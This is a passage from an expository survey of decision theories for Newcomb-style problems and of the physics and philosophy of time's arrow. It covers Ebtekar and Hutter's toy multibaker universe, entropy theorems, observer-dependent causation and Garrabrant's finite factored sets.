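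The theories diverge even more if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees both boxes full. Under functional decision theory, she should leave it, because someone who would take it would rarely find the million there. Under causal and evidential decision theory, she should take it, since she can already see the million. Dummett's defence of bringing about the past limits what the agent may know, but Garrett (2016) argues in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past* that no such limit is necessary. Functional decision theory doesn't require the woman to be ignorant of what is in the boxes either.

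*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) takes another example from an old story. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's movements very reliably, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. Under causal decision theory, as soon as the man becomes confident that he will go to one city, the other looks safer. Functional decision theory lets him conclude that Death will find him either way, so he may as well stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey.

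Functional decision theory needs a way to tell when something is computing the agent's decision function, a point the philosopher William MacAskill pressed in 2019. Suppose people from Berlin nearly always take one box, and a predictor looks only at where people grew up. This predictor might be as accurate as one that models their reasoning in detail, but the theory would recommend taking both boxes instead of one. Many realistic predictors would fall between these two. Another difficulty is mathematical. The function has only one correct output, so asking what would follow from a different one is like asking what would follow if 2 + 3 were 6. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general theory of such questions.

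Ebtekar and Hutter think that natural selection would usually favour agents who compare the future results of their possible actions. They interpret each possible action as representing a competing agent who faces the same situation but decides by a different algorithm. An intelligence that can imagine being each of these agents, and then does what the most successful one would do, has the best chance of surviving. In a population that often met Newcomb's predictor, the agents who take one box would be the most successful. Ebtekar and Hutter suggest investigating whether human psychology already contains such exceptions to forward-looking reasoning.

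## A solvable toy universe: how ignoring detail gives causation a direction

Nobody can solve the equations of motion for an egg in a pan or a person walking on a beach, so most arguments about records and influence rely on what seems plausible. Ebtekar and Hutter designed a toy universe, the causal multibaker map, simple enough to solve exactly. Its laws are deterministic and work equally well in reverse. Yet someone who ignores its finest details sees random events with causes and effects, entropy that never falls, and records of only one direction in time.

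### Kneading a square

The toy universe is based on the baker's map, a standard example of chaos that treats a square like a piece of dough. To apply the map, stretch the square to m times its width while squashing it to 1/m of its height, cut the strip into m equal pieces, and stack them to make a square again. A point (x, y), with both coordinates between 0 and 1, moves to

x′ = mx − ⌊mx⌋

y′ = (y + ⌊mx⌋) / m

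where ⌊mx⌋ is mx rounded down to a whole number. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, uses this map as a stand-in for Newton's mechanics because the two have a lot in common. The map is deterministic and reversible, and it preserves area, just as Newton's laws preserve volume in the space of microstates. Swapping x and y plays the same role as reversing every velocity in a gas. If we swap them, apply the map and swap them again, we have gone one step back in time.

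The map looks much simpler in terms of digits. With m = 10, it takes the point x = 0.314, y = 0.27 to x = 0.14, y = 0.327. The first digit of x has moved to the front of y, and the other digits have shifted along. If we write the digits of y backwards, followed by those of x forwards, the point becomes a single row:

… 7 2 | 3 1 4 …

Applying the map shifts the whole row one place to the left past the dividing mark.

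Suppose an observer can see only the first digit of each coordinate. At the start, we specify the first two digits of x and y, and all values of the later digits are equally likely. The entropy of what the observer sees is still zero after one step, then 3.3 bits after two and its maximum of 6.6 bits after three. Running the map backwards from the same start gives the same figures, so entropy rises in both directions away from the moment we specified the state.

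A single square has nothing else to record or influence. In 1992 the physicist Pierre Gaspard linked many squares in a row to make a multibaker map, in which a point moves from square to square like a diffusing particle. Altaner and Vollmer (2012) extended the row to a network in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics*. Their maps can imitate any Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Ebtekar and Hutter added interaction between several such systems.

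### Visible states and hidden digits

Each system in the toy universe has a microstate with two parts. One is a visible state x, such as a position on a line. The other is a row of hidden digits that goes on for ever in both directions:

(x, (…, r₋₁, r₀, r₁, r₂, …))

Each digit is a whole number from 0 to m − 1. Coarse-graining here means keeping track of x and ignoring the digits. When a system changes, two things happen:

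1. Its hidden digits all shift one place to the left, which brings a new digit to the centre.
2. A fixed rule f turns the visible state and the central digit into a new visible state and a new central digit.

The rule can also depend on the visible states of other systems, which is how one system influences another. The rule never turns two different pairs into the same pair, so anyone who knows the exact result can undo the step.

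All the randomness comes from the starting condition, which is the toy universe's Past Hypothesis. The visible states can start in any way, but the hidden digits must be independent of one another and of the visible states, and each digit must be equally likely to have any of its m values. The digits are like dice rolled before the universe began and left covered until the shift brings them to the centre.

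Each step uses a die that no earlier step has touched, so the roll is independent of everything that has happened so far. The probability that a system goes from x to x′ is the share of the m digits for which f takes it there. This probability depends only on f and on the visible states that f uses. To get the probability of a whole visible history, we multiply these probabilities, as we did for smoking, bad breath and cancer. The visible variables therefore obey a causal graph whose arrows all point away from the starting time.

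### A walker and a copy

Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with two systems, three steps and dice that show 0, 1 or 2. Both systems start at 0. First, system 1 moves by −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. Then system 2 copies system 1's position, and finally system 1 takes another random step. The rule for the random steps is

f(x, r) = (x + r − 1, r)

so system 1 moves down if the die shows 0, stays put if it shows 1 and moves up if it shows 2. To make the copy, system 2 compares its own number with system 1's bit by bit, as in the reversible computer memory that Mlodinow and Brun describe. Because system 2 starts at 0, the result is simply system 1's position.

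If the two dice show 2 and 0, for example, system 1 goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, while system 2 changes to 1 and stays there. The two dice have nine equally likely combinations, which give the following entropies in bits:

| Time | System 1 | System 2 | Both together | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
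| 3 | 2.20 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 0.61 |

At time 3 the copy still holds all 1.58 bits about where system 1 was at time 1, but only 0.61 bits about where system 1 is now. If system 1 kept walking, the 0.61 bits would fall to 0.33 after one more step and 0.22 after two.

In the causal graph, system 1's early position has one arrow to the copy and another to its own later position. As with smoking, the probabilities would fit other arrows equally well, such as one from the later position back to the early one. To see what makes the forward arrows special, suppose we change the universe so that system 1 stands still in the first step. In the last step, it still moves down, stays or moves up with a probability of one third each, but the probabilities for that step in reverse are different. In the original version, if system 1 ended at 0, it had come from −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Now it has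 certainly come from 0. The forward probabilities of a step depend only on the rule for that step, while the backward ones also depend on what happened earlier. For Ebtekar and Hutter, this difference gives causation its direction.

The copying step can represent either a record or an influence. If system 1 is a scene and system 2 is a camera, the camera ends up with a record of the scene. If system 1 is an agent and system 2 is a lamp with several settings, the same step is the agent's influence on the lamp. Either way, system 2 contains information about what system 1 did only after they interact.

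### Running it backwards

Since every step is reversible, we can undo the steps from the exact microstate at time 3. When the dice show 2 and 0, system 1 is at 0 and system 2 is at 1. Undoing the last step takes system 1 to 1, undoing the copying returns system 2 to 0, and undoing the first step returns system 1 to 0.

In reverse, this universe would look very strange to someone who saw only the visible states. System 1 seems to move at random, but it always arrives at the position stored in system 2, even though the two do not interact during that step. It then goes to 0 from wherever it is. Ebtekar and Hutter call these events "miracles". They happen because the dice have already determined system 1's moves. The dice are therefore correlated with its position, and in reverse they take it back along the same path.

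Suppose that at time 3 someone replaces all the hidden digits with newly rolled ones, leaves the visible states alone, and then runs the steps in reverse. System 1 takes two more random steps instead of retracing its path, and can end up anywhere from −4 to 4. It arrives at the position stored in system 2 only one time in three, and otherwise system 2 does not return to 0. Ebtekar and Hutter compare this to trying to unstir a cup of coffee by moving the spoon backwards.

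If someone also sets both visible states to 0 at time 3, the whole story runs in the opposite direction. System 1's entropy in the three versions, in bits, is:

| Starting condition | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh dice at time 0, both systems at 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.20 |
| Fresh dice at time 3, visible states unchanged | 2.75 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.20 |
| Fresh dice at time 3, both systems at 0 | 2.20 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |

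In the last version, system 2 at time 0 already contains a perfect copy of system 1's state at time 2. Anyone living in that universe would think of time 3 as the distant past. Ebtekar and Hutter call this kind of model, whose arrows run back from a condition at the end, the *dual* of the original.

Ebtekar compares the past to "down". Just as down points towards the centre of the Earth wherever we stand, the past always lies towards the starting condition. If that condition holds at some time in the middle of history, there is a future on each side of it. Ebtekar and Hutter mention a proposal by Boyle, Finn and Turok that something similar may be true of the Big Bang, with a mirror-image universe on the other side.

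Ebtekar proved for single systems that the starting microstates need only have a smooth probability distribution, not a uniform one. The shift keeps bringing in digits from further out, and under a smooth distribution those digits are almost uniform. The visible behaviour may be irregular near the start, but it approaches that of a Markov chain. How fast this happens does not depend on f, so if f mixes the visible states slowly enough, the direction of time is well established long before entropy reaches its maximum.

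### Why entropy cannot fall

In the toy universe, the second law of thermodynamics is a theorem that follows from a property called double stochasticity. In any random process, the probabilities of going from a given state to each possible next state add up to 1. The process is *doubly* stochastic if the probabilities of arriving at a given state from each possible earlier state also add up to 1. System 1's random step is doubly stochastic because each position can be reached from three positions, each with a probability of one third. Wiping a one-bit memory is not doubly stochastic, because both 0 and 1 lead to 0 with certainty, so the probabilities of arriving at 0 add up to 2.

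The reversibility of f makes the process doubly stochastic. A given visible state can be combined with m different digits. Because f is reversible, exactly m pairs lead to these m combinations. Each pair contributes a probability of 1/m, so the transition probabilities into the state sum to 1. Conversely, Ebtekar and Hutter show how to construct a suitable f for any doubly stochastic process whose probabilities are multiples of 1/m.

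To see why entropy cannot fall, let p(x) be the probability of visible state x before a step. The probability of state x′ afterwards is

q(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x) p(x)

By double stochasticity, the weights P(x′ | x) add up to 1 over all x, so each new probability is an average of old ones. Averaging makes the probabilities more even. Shannon's entropy is the sum of a term h(p) = p log₂(1/p) for each state, and the graph of h is an arch, so h of an average is never less than the average of h:

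h(q(x′)) ≥ Σₓ P(x′ | x) h(p(x))

When we add this up over all x′, the left side becomes the entropy after the step. The right side becomes the entropy before the step, because the transition probabilities out of each x also add up to 1. Ebtekar and Hutter find it a little ironic that the irreversible growth of entropy follows from the reversibility of f.

This proof applies only to a system that nothing outside it influences. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a second version for a system A that is influenced by another system, B. It concerns the conditional entropy H(A|B), which is how uncertain someone who knows B still is about A. As long as only A and B influence A, and only B influences B, this quantity cannot fall. There are three cases:

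- If a step changes neither system, H(A|B) stays the same.
- If a step changes A, we can treat A and B as one system with no outside influence. Their joint entropy cannot fall, and B has not changed, so H(A|B) cannot fall either.
- If a step changes B, then B is only processing what it already contains, which cannot give it any new information about A. This is known as the data processing inequality.

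A's own entropy can still fall, because H(A) = H(A|B) + I(A:B) and the mutual information can fall. For instance, after system 2 has copied system 1's position, system 1 could subtract the copy from its own position. This would return system 1 to 0 and reduce its entropy from 1.58 bits to zero. The entropy of system 1 given the copy is zero both before and after, so the whole drop comes from lost mutual information. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) analyse Maxwell's demon in the same way in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*. The demon can lower the gas's entropy, but its measurements fill its memory with data.

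Both theorems are about Shannon entropy, which describes a probability distribution, whereas the actual universe is in only one state at a time. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* therefore uses *algorithmic* entropy, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the coarse-grained state, plus a correction if some macrostates are larger than others. A gas whose molecules are all in one place has low algorithmic entropy because a short program can print the same coordinates repeatedly.

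Ebtekar and Hutter show that if the visible process is a suitable Markov chain, its algorithmic entropy almost never falls noticeably between two given times. Apart from a small constant, the chance of a drop of 1,000 bits or more is less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A 1,000-bit drop is only about 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin, which is negligible for any everyday object. The main disadvantage of algorithmic entropy is that no program can calculate it exactly for every state.

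### Why nothing records the future

For Ebtekar and Hutter, a record has to be correct regardless of the dynamics of the system it records. System 2 meets this requirement for system 1's position at time 1. If system 1 had started somewhere else, or jumped ten places at a time, the copy would still be correct.

System 2 at time 2 is not also a record of where system 1 will be at time 3. If system 1 stands still after the copying, the number in system 2 will turn out to be right. But if system 1 takes a random step, its new position depends on a new die roll, which is unconnected to anything in system 2. Whatever system 2 contains, some dynamics for system 1 would make it wrong about the future, so it does not meet the definition of a record. But nothing system 1 does after time 2 can make the copy wrong about time 1.

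This argument doesn't explicitly use entropy, unlike Wolpert and Kipper's explanation of photographs and similar memories. But it still needs a ready state, because we can read system 1's position from the copy only if we know that system 2 started at 0.

Ebtekar and Hutter acknowledge this difficulty. Someone who assumes nothing, and so treats all microstates of the universe as equally likely, in effect assumes that the universe is in equilibrium, which brings back the problem of Boltzmann brains. They mention two possible solutions but don't settle on either. One is to take some knowledge of physics for granted, including the early and present entropy of the universe, as Scharnhorst and colleagues propose. The other is to give simpler hypotheses a higher probability from the start.

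### Does causation come before entropy?

Several physicists, including Rovelli, derive the direction of causation from the rise of entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter instead start from causation. They argue that this is more reasonable, mainly because the second law permits things that causal structure forbids.

Consider two coins in separate sealed boxes, both showing heads. Some time later, each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but the two coins always match. The entropy of each coin has gone up from 0 to 1 bit, and so has their joint entropy:

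H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A:B) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

The second law allows two isolated coins to start matching for no reason, since no entropy has fallen, but it would be very odd. It can't happen in a causal graph, because two correlated variables must have a common cause or one must cause the other. In the toy universe, each coin would use its own dice, and their joint entropy would rise to 2 bits.

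Ebtekar made the same point earlier against Carroll, who had written that increasing entropy is the only reason for the large-scale difference between past and future. Ebtekar also describes a case where causation has a direction even though entropy does not rise. A frictionless pendulum swings back and forth once every two seconds. If someone places it on the left, it will be on the right one second later, but placing it does not affect where it was one second earlier.

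The coins are a good argument against any account that relies on the second law alone. They are less of a problem for Albert and Loewer, because the Mentaculus also includes a uniform probability distribution over the initial microstates, which plays the same role as the fair dice. Ebtekar presents his theorems as support for their view. Stradis's account of footprints and towels relies on microscopic conditions being independent at the start, and the toy universe helps his case by making it possible to calculate the consequences of that independence.

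The claim that causation is entirely independent of entropy is harder to accept. In a version of the toy universe with a limited number of positions, the visible states could also start out completely random, with their entropy already at its maximum. Ebtekar shows that for a single Markov chain like this, the backward probabilities are as regular as the forward ones. The same is true with several systems. Arrows pointing backwards would then describe the visible history just as well, and system 2's copy would record nothing. A detectable causal direction therefore requires both fair dice and visible states that start below maximum entropy. If so, the causal direction and the rise of entropy both come from the starting condition, and neither is the source of the other.

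*The Causal Second Law* (Gyenis, 2026) supports this conclusion using a different notion of cause. Suppose a burning match among flammable material almost always leads to a burned-down house. Then almost every microstate that fits the first description must develop into one that fits the second. The laws never turn two different microstates into the same one, so at least as many must fit the second description as the first. In this sense, entropy cannot fall from cause to effect. But if a later state of affairs determines an earlier one, the same reasoning applies with the later one as the cause, by Gyenis's definition, and entropy can then fall over time.

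Gyenis proves that, trivial cases aside, causes always come before their effects if and only if this entropy never falls over time. This equivalence does not show which explains the other. He also questions attempts to derive the direction of causation from thermodynamics, because they assume that thermodynamics has a direction in time without explaining why.

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, trace both directions to a single principle. They propose that a system's starting state typically contains no information about the law governing it, so knowing one does not shorten the description of the other. The toy universe fits this principle because its dice start out unrelated to f. By the end, the used digits and the visible states are related in a way that depends on f.

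Ebtekar objects that under deterministic laws this approach makes entropy grow far too slowly. A short program can calculate any later state from the starting state, the law and the time elapsed, so algorithmic entropy can grow no faster than the logarithm of that time. He thinks the principle makes much more sense for random dynamics, like those of the visible states.

### How far the toy universe resembles ours

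Ebtekar and Hutter say they can draw no definite conclusions about the real universe. They built their map to have a fresh die ready for every step. In a real gas, chaos might have a similar effect by magnifying tiny differences until they become visible. So might decoherence, in which a quantum system's characteristic correlations leak into its surroundings. But nobody has worked out in general when a coarse-grained description of a real system behaves even approximately like a Markov chain.

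*Stochastic Thermodynamics, Reversible Dynamical Systems and Information Theory* (2012) similarly notes that the earlier multibaker maps satisfy exactly an assumption that is only approximately true of any real dynamics, and that they do not represent small thermodynamic systems. However, some evidence suggests that the general pattern extends beyond toy models. According to *The Markovianity of Time* (2026), the usual approximation for a quantum system in contact with its surroundings is time-symmetric, and the direction of time comes from the initial state.

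The toy universe also has no quantum mechanics or expanding space, and its time moves in steps. Unlike the laws of physics, which are the same everywhere and always, its rule can differ from step to step. This makes it easy to keep two systems apart for a while. Ebtekar's earlier manuscript describes a version with uniform laws, but influences spread so readily there that it is hard to isolate anything.

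Ebtekar and Hutter suggest, but do not prove, a reason why agents that evolved in such a universe would care about the future. If f is the same at every step, so are the forward probabilities, and natural selection can adapt creatures to them over many generations. The backward probabilities keep changing, and they lead back to the starting condition whatever f is.

Another limit is that nothing outside the universe could intervene on it. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore accept that the graph of the whole universe is only a Bayesian network, but they argue that interventions still make sense for the universe's parts. Someone who models system 2 and leaves out system 1 will see system 2 jump to −1, 0 or 1 for no reason within the model, just as if someone had applied do(X = x). If the universe contains many copies of system 2 in different surroundings, all these interventions may actually happen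 somewhere.

They add that in the toy universe, Pearl's interventions agree with Lewis's idea of the closest possible world. They measure the distance between two universes by how many rules differ, and break ties by how many states differ. The closest universe in which a system had some other state is then one where only the rule for that step differs and everything earlier stays the same. But this seems to require holding the starting condition fixed. Otherwise we could change the rule for the *next* step instead, keeping the future the same and letting the past differ, as in Elga's story of the egg. If there were more future than past, that universe would differ in fewer states and so count as closer.

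The expression do(X = x) therefore describes an embedded agent's action only in a model that leaves out the causes of that action. The agent can still use such a model to plan.

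## The same world seen through other variables: does the direction depend on the observer

In the toy universe, causation has a direction only for someone who ignores the hidden digits. If our world is similar, the direction might depend on which details an observer ignores. Ismael (2023) argues in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation* that causation has an objective direction in the large-scale world, but asks whether a different observer of the same world could see it reversed.

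She begins with Pearl's remark that scientists applying his method choose some variables to set from outside and let the others respond, and that this choice determines which way the arrows point. They usually set the earlier variables, but the mathematics also allows them to set the later ones. We can therefore define a reversed intervention, in which we set a variable, cut its ties to whatever comes *after* it, and work out what happens to earlier variables.

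Suppose a woman is deciding whether to dig a hole on a beach that still has yesterday's footprints. Given the Past Hypothesis, the footprints make it nearly certain that someone walked there, whether or not she digs. In Ismael's terms, the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis together screen off the past from what she does now. We know of no similar condition at the end of the universe, so nothing screens off tomorrow's beach from her digging.

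Without the Past Hypothesis, the asymmetry disappears. A hole in the sand will probably be shallower in an hour, and without the hypothesis, the time-symmetric laws would make it equally probable that the hole was shallower an hour ago. Setting the hole's depth would then change the probable past in the same way as the probable future. Ismael concludes that the asymmetry comes from the low-entropy beginning, which is a fact about the world and not the experimenter's choice.

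This argument covers only past events that could have left a large-scale record. In Frisch's example of the pianist, the only record of what she played is her own choice of ending. Ismael answers that an intervention on the choice would break its connection to what she played before. Ordinary interventions do this, but reversed ones preserve connections to the past, so in that case the argument works only if there is some other record. Price thinks Ismael also has to appeal to the agent's own direction in time.

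### Could an agent see effects run backwards?

The screening off works only for macrostates, and there are countless other ways to group microstates. Ismael imagines keeping every particle in the world as it is and adding an agent whose senses pick out different variables. Could this agent see its actions affect what we call the past?

If any grouping is allowed, the direction trivially depends on the observer. Suppose we follow for a hundred years every trajectory that leaves an ordinary macrostate, then reverse them all. The resulting points form a new set that we can declare a macrostate. It has the same volume as the original, because the laws preserve volume, but Ismael describes it as "highly fibrillated", meaning that it is made of extremely fine threads.

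The baker's map shows how quickly this happens. The points whose x coordinate starts with the digit 3 form a single strip one tenth as wide as the square. The first step of the map makes this 3 the first digit of y, and each later step moves it one place further along. After three steps, the set consists of 100 strips, each a thousandth of the height of the square. After ten steps, there are a billion strips, each 10⁻¹⁰ of the height. An observer who could see only the tenth digit of y would find it random at first and certain to be 3 after ten steps. For this observer, entropy would fall from 3.3 bits to zero.

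But an agent would need a sensor that responds to the tenth digit and ignores the nine before it. In a real gas, it would have to detect exact relationships between the positions and velocities of an enormous number of molecules. Ismael treats agents as part of physics, so she considers only those that could exist inside the world, with physical sensors and actuators (parts that act on the world).

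Ismael relies on a model of such an agent that Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021) developed in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*. According to her, the model shows that any such agent has to be aligned with rising entropy because of the energy it uses. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) had already written in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* that such an agent can't function in a world in thermal equilibrium.

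Ismael also thinks it is no accident that people and animals perceive macrostates. She compares agents to the turbines in a dam. The physics of a turbine explains why it turns with the current, but turbines exist because the current is there to exploit. Similarly, she argues, agents exist because rising entropy gives them records to read and regularities to use.

To explain why they don't track microscopic details, she borrows a model from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. An organism called sea moss can either grow spikes all the time or grow them only when it detects a chemical that sea slugs produce. Suppose slugs are present 20 per cent of the time. Having spikes is worth 10 units when slugs are present, and not having them is worth 1 unit when slugs are absent. If the chemical is equally reliable in both situations, relying on it is better than always growing spikes only if it is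 right more than 71 per cent of the time.

Microscopic details would rarely be such a useful cue. Even the exact state of a nearby object would not let an animal predict what the object will do, because stray air molecules and radiation also affect it. Once the animal knows the macrostate, the details usually don't help it predict the large-scale future, and recording them takes energy. This explains why agents like us would not evolve to use the scattered sets, but it doesn't rule out some simpler set of variables, in a world like ours, for which entropy falls.

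### Rovelli's coloured balls

Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, suggests that the variables through which we interact with the universe may explain why its entropy was low in the past. The early universe may have been in an ordinary microstate that appears special only in those variables, just as the sky appears to rotate because the Earth does.

He imagines a box of balls that move around and mix. Suppose there are 100 balls, with 50 on each side at noon and again at one o'clock, and that an hour is long enough to mix them thoroughly. Paint the 50 balls that are on the right at noon yellow. In a copy of the same history, paint the 50 balls that are on the left at one o'clock red. If we note only which side each painted ball is on, this is what we should expect:

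| | Noon | One o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow balls on the right | 50 of 50 | About 25 of 50 |
| Entropy of the yellow balls | 0 | About 32k |
| Red balls on the left | About 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Entropy of the red balls | About 32k | 0 |

The balls move in exactly the same way in both cases. For someone who tracks the yellow balls, entropy rises from noon to one o'clock, and for someone who tracks the red balls it falls.

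Rovelli argues that physical interactions determine which variables define a system's entropy. This is his reply to the objection that the paint is an arbitrary choice, whereas a cup of tea cools whatever anyone chooses. For example, the entropy that describes a box of air depends on whether the air pushes on a single piston, or on two pistons with filters that let through only oxygen or only nitrogen. He therefore adds a small, light ball for every subset of the large ones, attracted only by the balls in that subset. One small ball interacts only with the yellow balls, so it is in contact with a system whose entropy rises from noon onwards, and another interacts only with the red balls.

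Rovelli conjectures that any sufficiently complex system contains some part relative to which the rest obeys the second law, in one direction of time or the other. Albert objected that nature has too few fundamental forces to provide the variety of interactions this would require. Rovelli answered that a single force can act through countless variables. Light, for instance, can vary in any number of ways, but human eyes reduce its colour to three numbers.

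Robert Wald asked why entropy wouldn't reach its maximum almost immediately, in about the time molecules take to collide. Rovelli replied that large systems can take far longer than that to reach equilibrium, and that the visible universe needs much more time than it has had.

Rovelli explains why we belong to such an unusual part of the world by saying that memory, evolution and life all require rising entropy, so creatures like us could not exist anywhere else. This seems to bring back Eddington's problem with chance fluctuations. Of all the possible groups of 50 balls, only one has every ball on the right at noon, but about 10²⁰ groups have exactly 40 there. If observers need only some order, most of them should interact with a world much less orderly than ours. Rovelli's example also has only one variable moving towards equilibrium, and he does not show that a small ball could keep records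 or act on them.

Ismael calls Rovelli's idea a more radical challenge than the one she has answered, and leaves it open. The model she relies on does not settle the question. Rovelli can accept that agents have to follow the rise of entropy in their surroundings and still hold that which entropy rises depends on how they interact with those surroundings. The two disagree about the low-entropy beginning, which Ismael treats as a fact about the world and Rovelli as possibly a fact about us.

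### When the direction depends on the available actions

Rovelli and Ismael mainly discuss what an agent can perceive. What it can *do* also matters, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, show with two averages. X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂, with each effect simply equal to its cause:

Y₁ = X₁

X₂ = Y₂

Think of X as the price of bread and Y as the price of sandwiches in two towns. In the first town, the sandwich shops follow the bakers, and in the second, the bakers follow the sandwich shops. If all four prices start at 10, then raising one of them by 2 has these results:

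| Action | Average price of bread | Average price of sandwiches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Raise X₁ (bread, first town) | 11 | 11 |
| Raise Y₁ (sandwiches, first town) | 10 | 11 |
| Raise X₂ (bread, second town) | 11 | 10 |
| Raise Y₂ (sandwiches, second town) | 11 | 11 |

An official who can act only in the first town will find that the average price of bread affects the average price of sandwiches, but not the reverse, while an official who can act only in the second town will find the opposite. Both are right about their own actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the causal direction between the averages is not a property of the system alone.

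One proposal defines causal direction relative to a list of available *elementary actions*. X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. Suppose an urn contains 5 blue and 10 red balls, and a player can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, add a red ball, or remove one. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but keeps the total at 15, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones, even though the swaps are the same.

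The example does not reverse time, since in each town one price still changes first and the other follows. It shows that the direction between large-scale variables can depend on the agent even when every small-scale cause has a fixed direction. This conclusion is therefore weaker than what Rovelli suggests, but it requires no conjecture.

### Inferring order without being given the variables

So far, someone has always had to choose the variables first. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, makes this point in *Finite Factored Sets*, his 2021 talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls it "kind of cheating" to say that Pearl infers causes from probabilities, because someone has already divided the world into variables for Pearl.

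Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possible worlds and treats every question about them as a variable. A *factorisation* is a set of questions, called factors, for which every combination of answers fits exactly one world. For the four worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11, one factorisation consists of the questions "What is the first bit?" and "What is the second bit?" Another consists of "What is the first bit?" and "Do the bits match?"

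The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that is enough to work out its value. Garrabrant defines time and independence from histories:

- X comes before Y if the history of X is part of the history of Y, but not all of it.
- X and Y are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.

Like the dice in Ebtekar and Hutter's toy universe, the factors determine everything else. Garrabrant's example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbours. The factors are the cells of the starting board. A cell's history consists of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two, including those nine.

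To connect this with data, he proved that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the framework, gives a simpler proof, and shows that checking all the distributions close to a given one is enough.

### Two bits and a noisy line

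Suppose X is a bit that someone sends down a noisy line and Y is the bit that arrives. The sender chooses 1 in 60 per cent of cases, and the line flips one bit in five, whichever bit it is:

| Sent (X) | Received (Y) | X xor Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 48% |

X and Y are correlated, but with only these two variables, Pearl's method can't determine whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Garrabrant also considers X xor Y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. X is independent of X xor Y because the bits differ 20 per cent of the time whether the sender chose 0 or 1.

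Call X xor Y Z. The argument that X comes before Y then has four steps:

1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X. Every factor in the history of X must therefore be in the history of Y or of Z. By step 1 it can't be in the history of Z, so it is in the history of Y.
3. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out Z, so by the same reasoning the whole history of Z is in the history of Y.
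4. Z varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X, so X comes before Y.

The first step assumes that the independence is not a coincidence. If two separate coins are fair, whether they match is independent of each coin, so the argument would put each coin before the other. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this kind of independence relies on exact probabilities. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the coins match 51 per cent of the time when the first shows heads and 49 per cent when it shows tails. With the noisy line, X and Z stay independent even if the sender's habits and the rate of errors both change. But if the line flipped 1s more often than 0s, X and Z would no longer be independent, and the argument would not apply.

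"Before" also has an unusual meaning here, because the method finds which variables depend on fewer sources of randomness, and these need not be the ones that occur first. If the sender remembers the bit perfectly and writes it down tomorrow, the note has the same history as the original bit, so it comes before the bit that arrived today. Garrabrant accepts that the order is partly about which concepts are basic. For example, if a symbol's colour and number are independent, its colour comes before an artificial property that combines the two.

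This method finds no order between the two average prices because both depend on the same two sources, X₁ and Y₂. That agrees with Janzing and Garrido Mejia, who say that only the available actions can give the averages a direction.

### What this could do for embedded agents

In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant (2021) explains why he wanted a new theory of time. He describes agency as "time travel" because an agent chooses an action by considering what would follow from it, so the consequence seems to cause the action. In Newcomb's problem, the woman's choice similarly seems to come before the predictor fills the boxes. He also describes two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Each program's cooperation then seems to cause the other's.

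Drawing all these arrows produces loops, which a causal graph can't contain. Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by separating simplified versions of things from the things themselves. An agent's *model* of the consequences comes first, then the action, and then the actual consequences. In Newcomb's problem, he wants a simplified version of the woman's action to come before the boxes are filled.

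Causal graphs handle this badly. If one variable is a simplified version of another, the natural arrow runs from the detailed variable to the simplified one, which is the wrong direction for his purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that such variables generally can't share a graph that represents all their independences. For example, a thermometer might respond, with some error, to the average energy of the molecules in a gas. The individual energies provide no further information about the reading once the average is known, and the average provides none once the individual energies are known. No causal graph can represent both of these independences and also the reading's dependence on the gas.

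Garrabrant wants a simplified variable never to come later than the detailed variable it can be worked out from. Histories give this order because the simplified variable needs no factors beyond those of the detailed one. In Newcomb's problem, the simplified action is whether the woman takes one box or two, and the detailed action is her exact movements. If the prediction matches the simplified action except for occasional random errors, the simplified action comes before both the prediction and the detailed action. This removes the loop, although the prediction still comes first in clock time.

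This doesn't settle whether she can influence the prediction. Suppose her brain state yesterday fixed both the prediction and the choice. The bare fact still comes before the prediction, but a causal decision theorist will say that yesterday's brain state is responsible for both. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe the same difficulty for any variable that perfectly copies a common cause. Passive observation can't distinguish the copy from the cause, and the difference matters only if some action can change one without changing the other.

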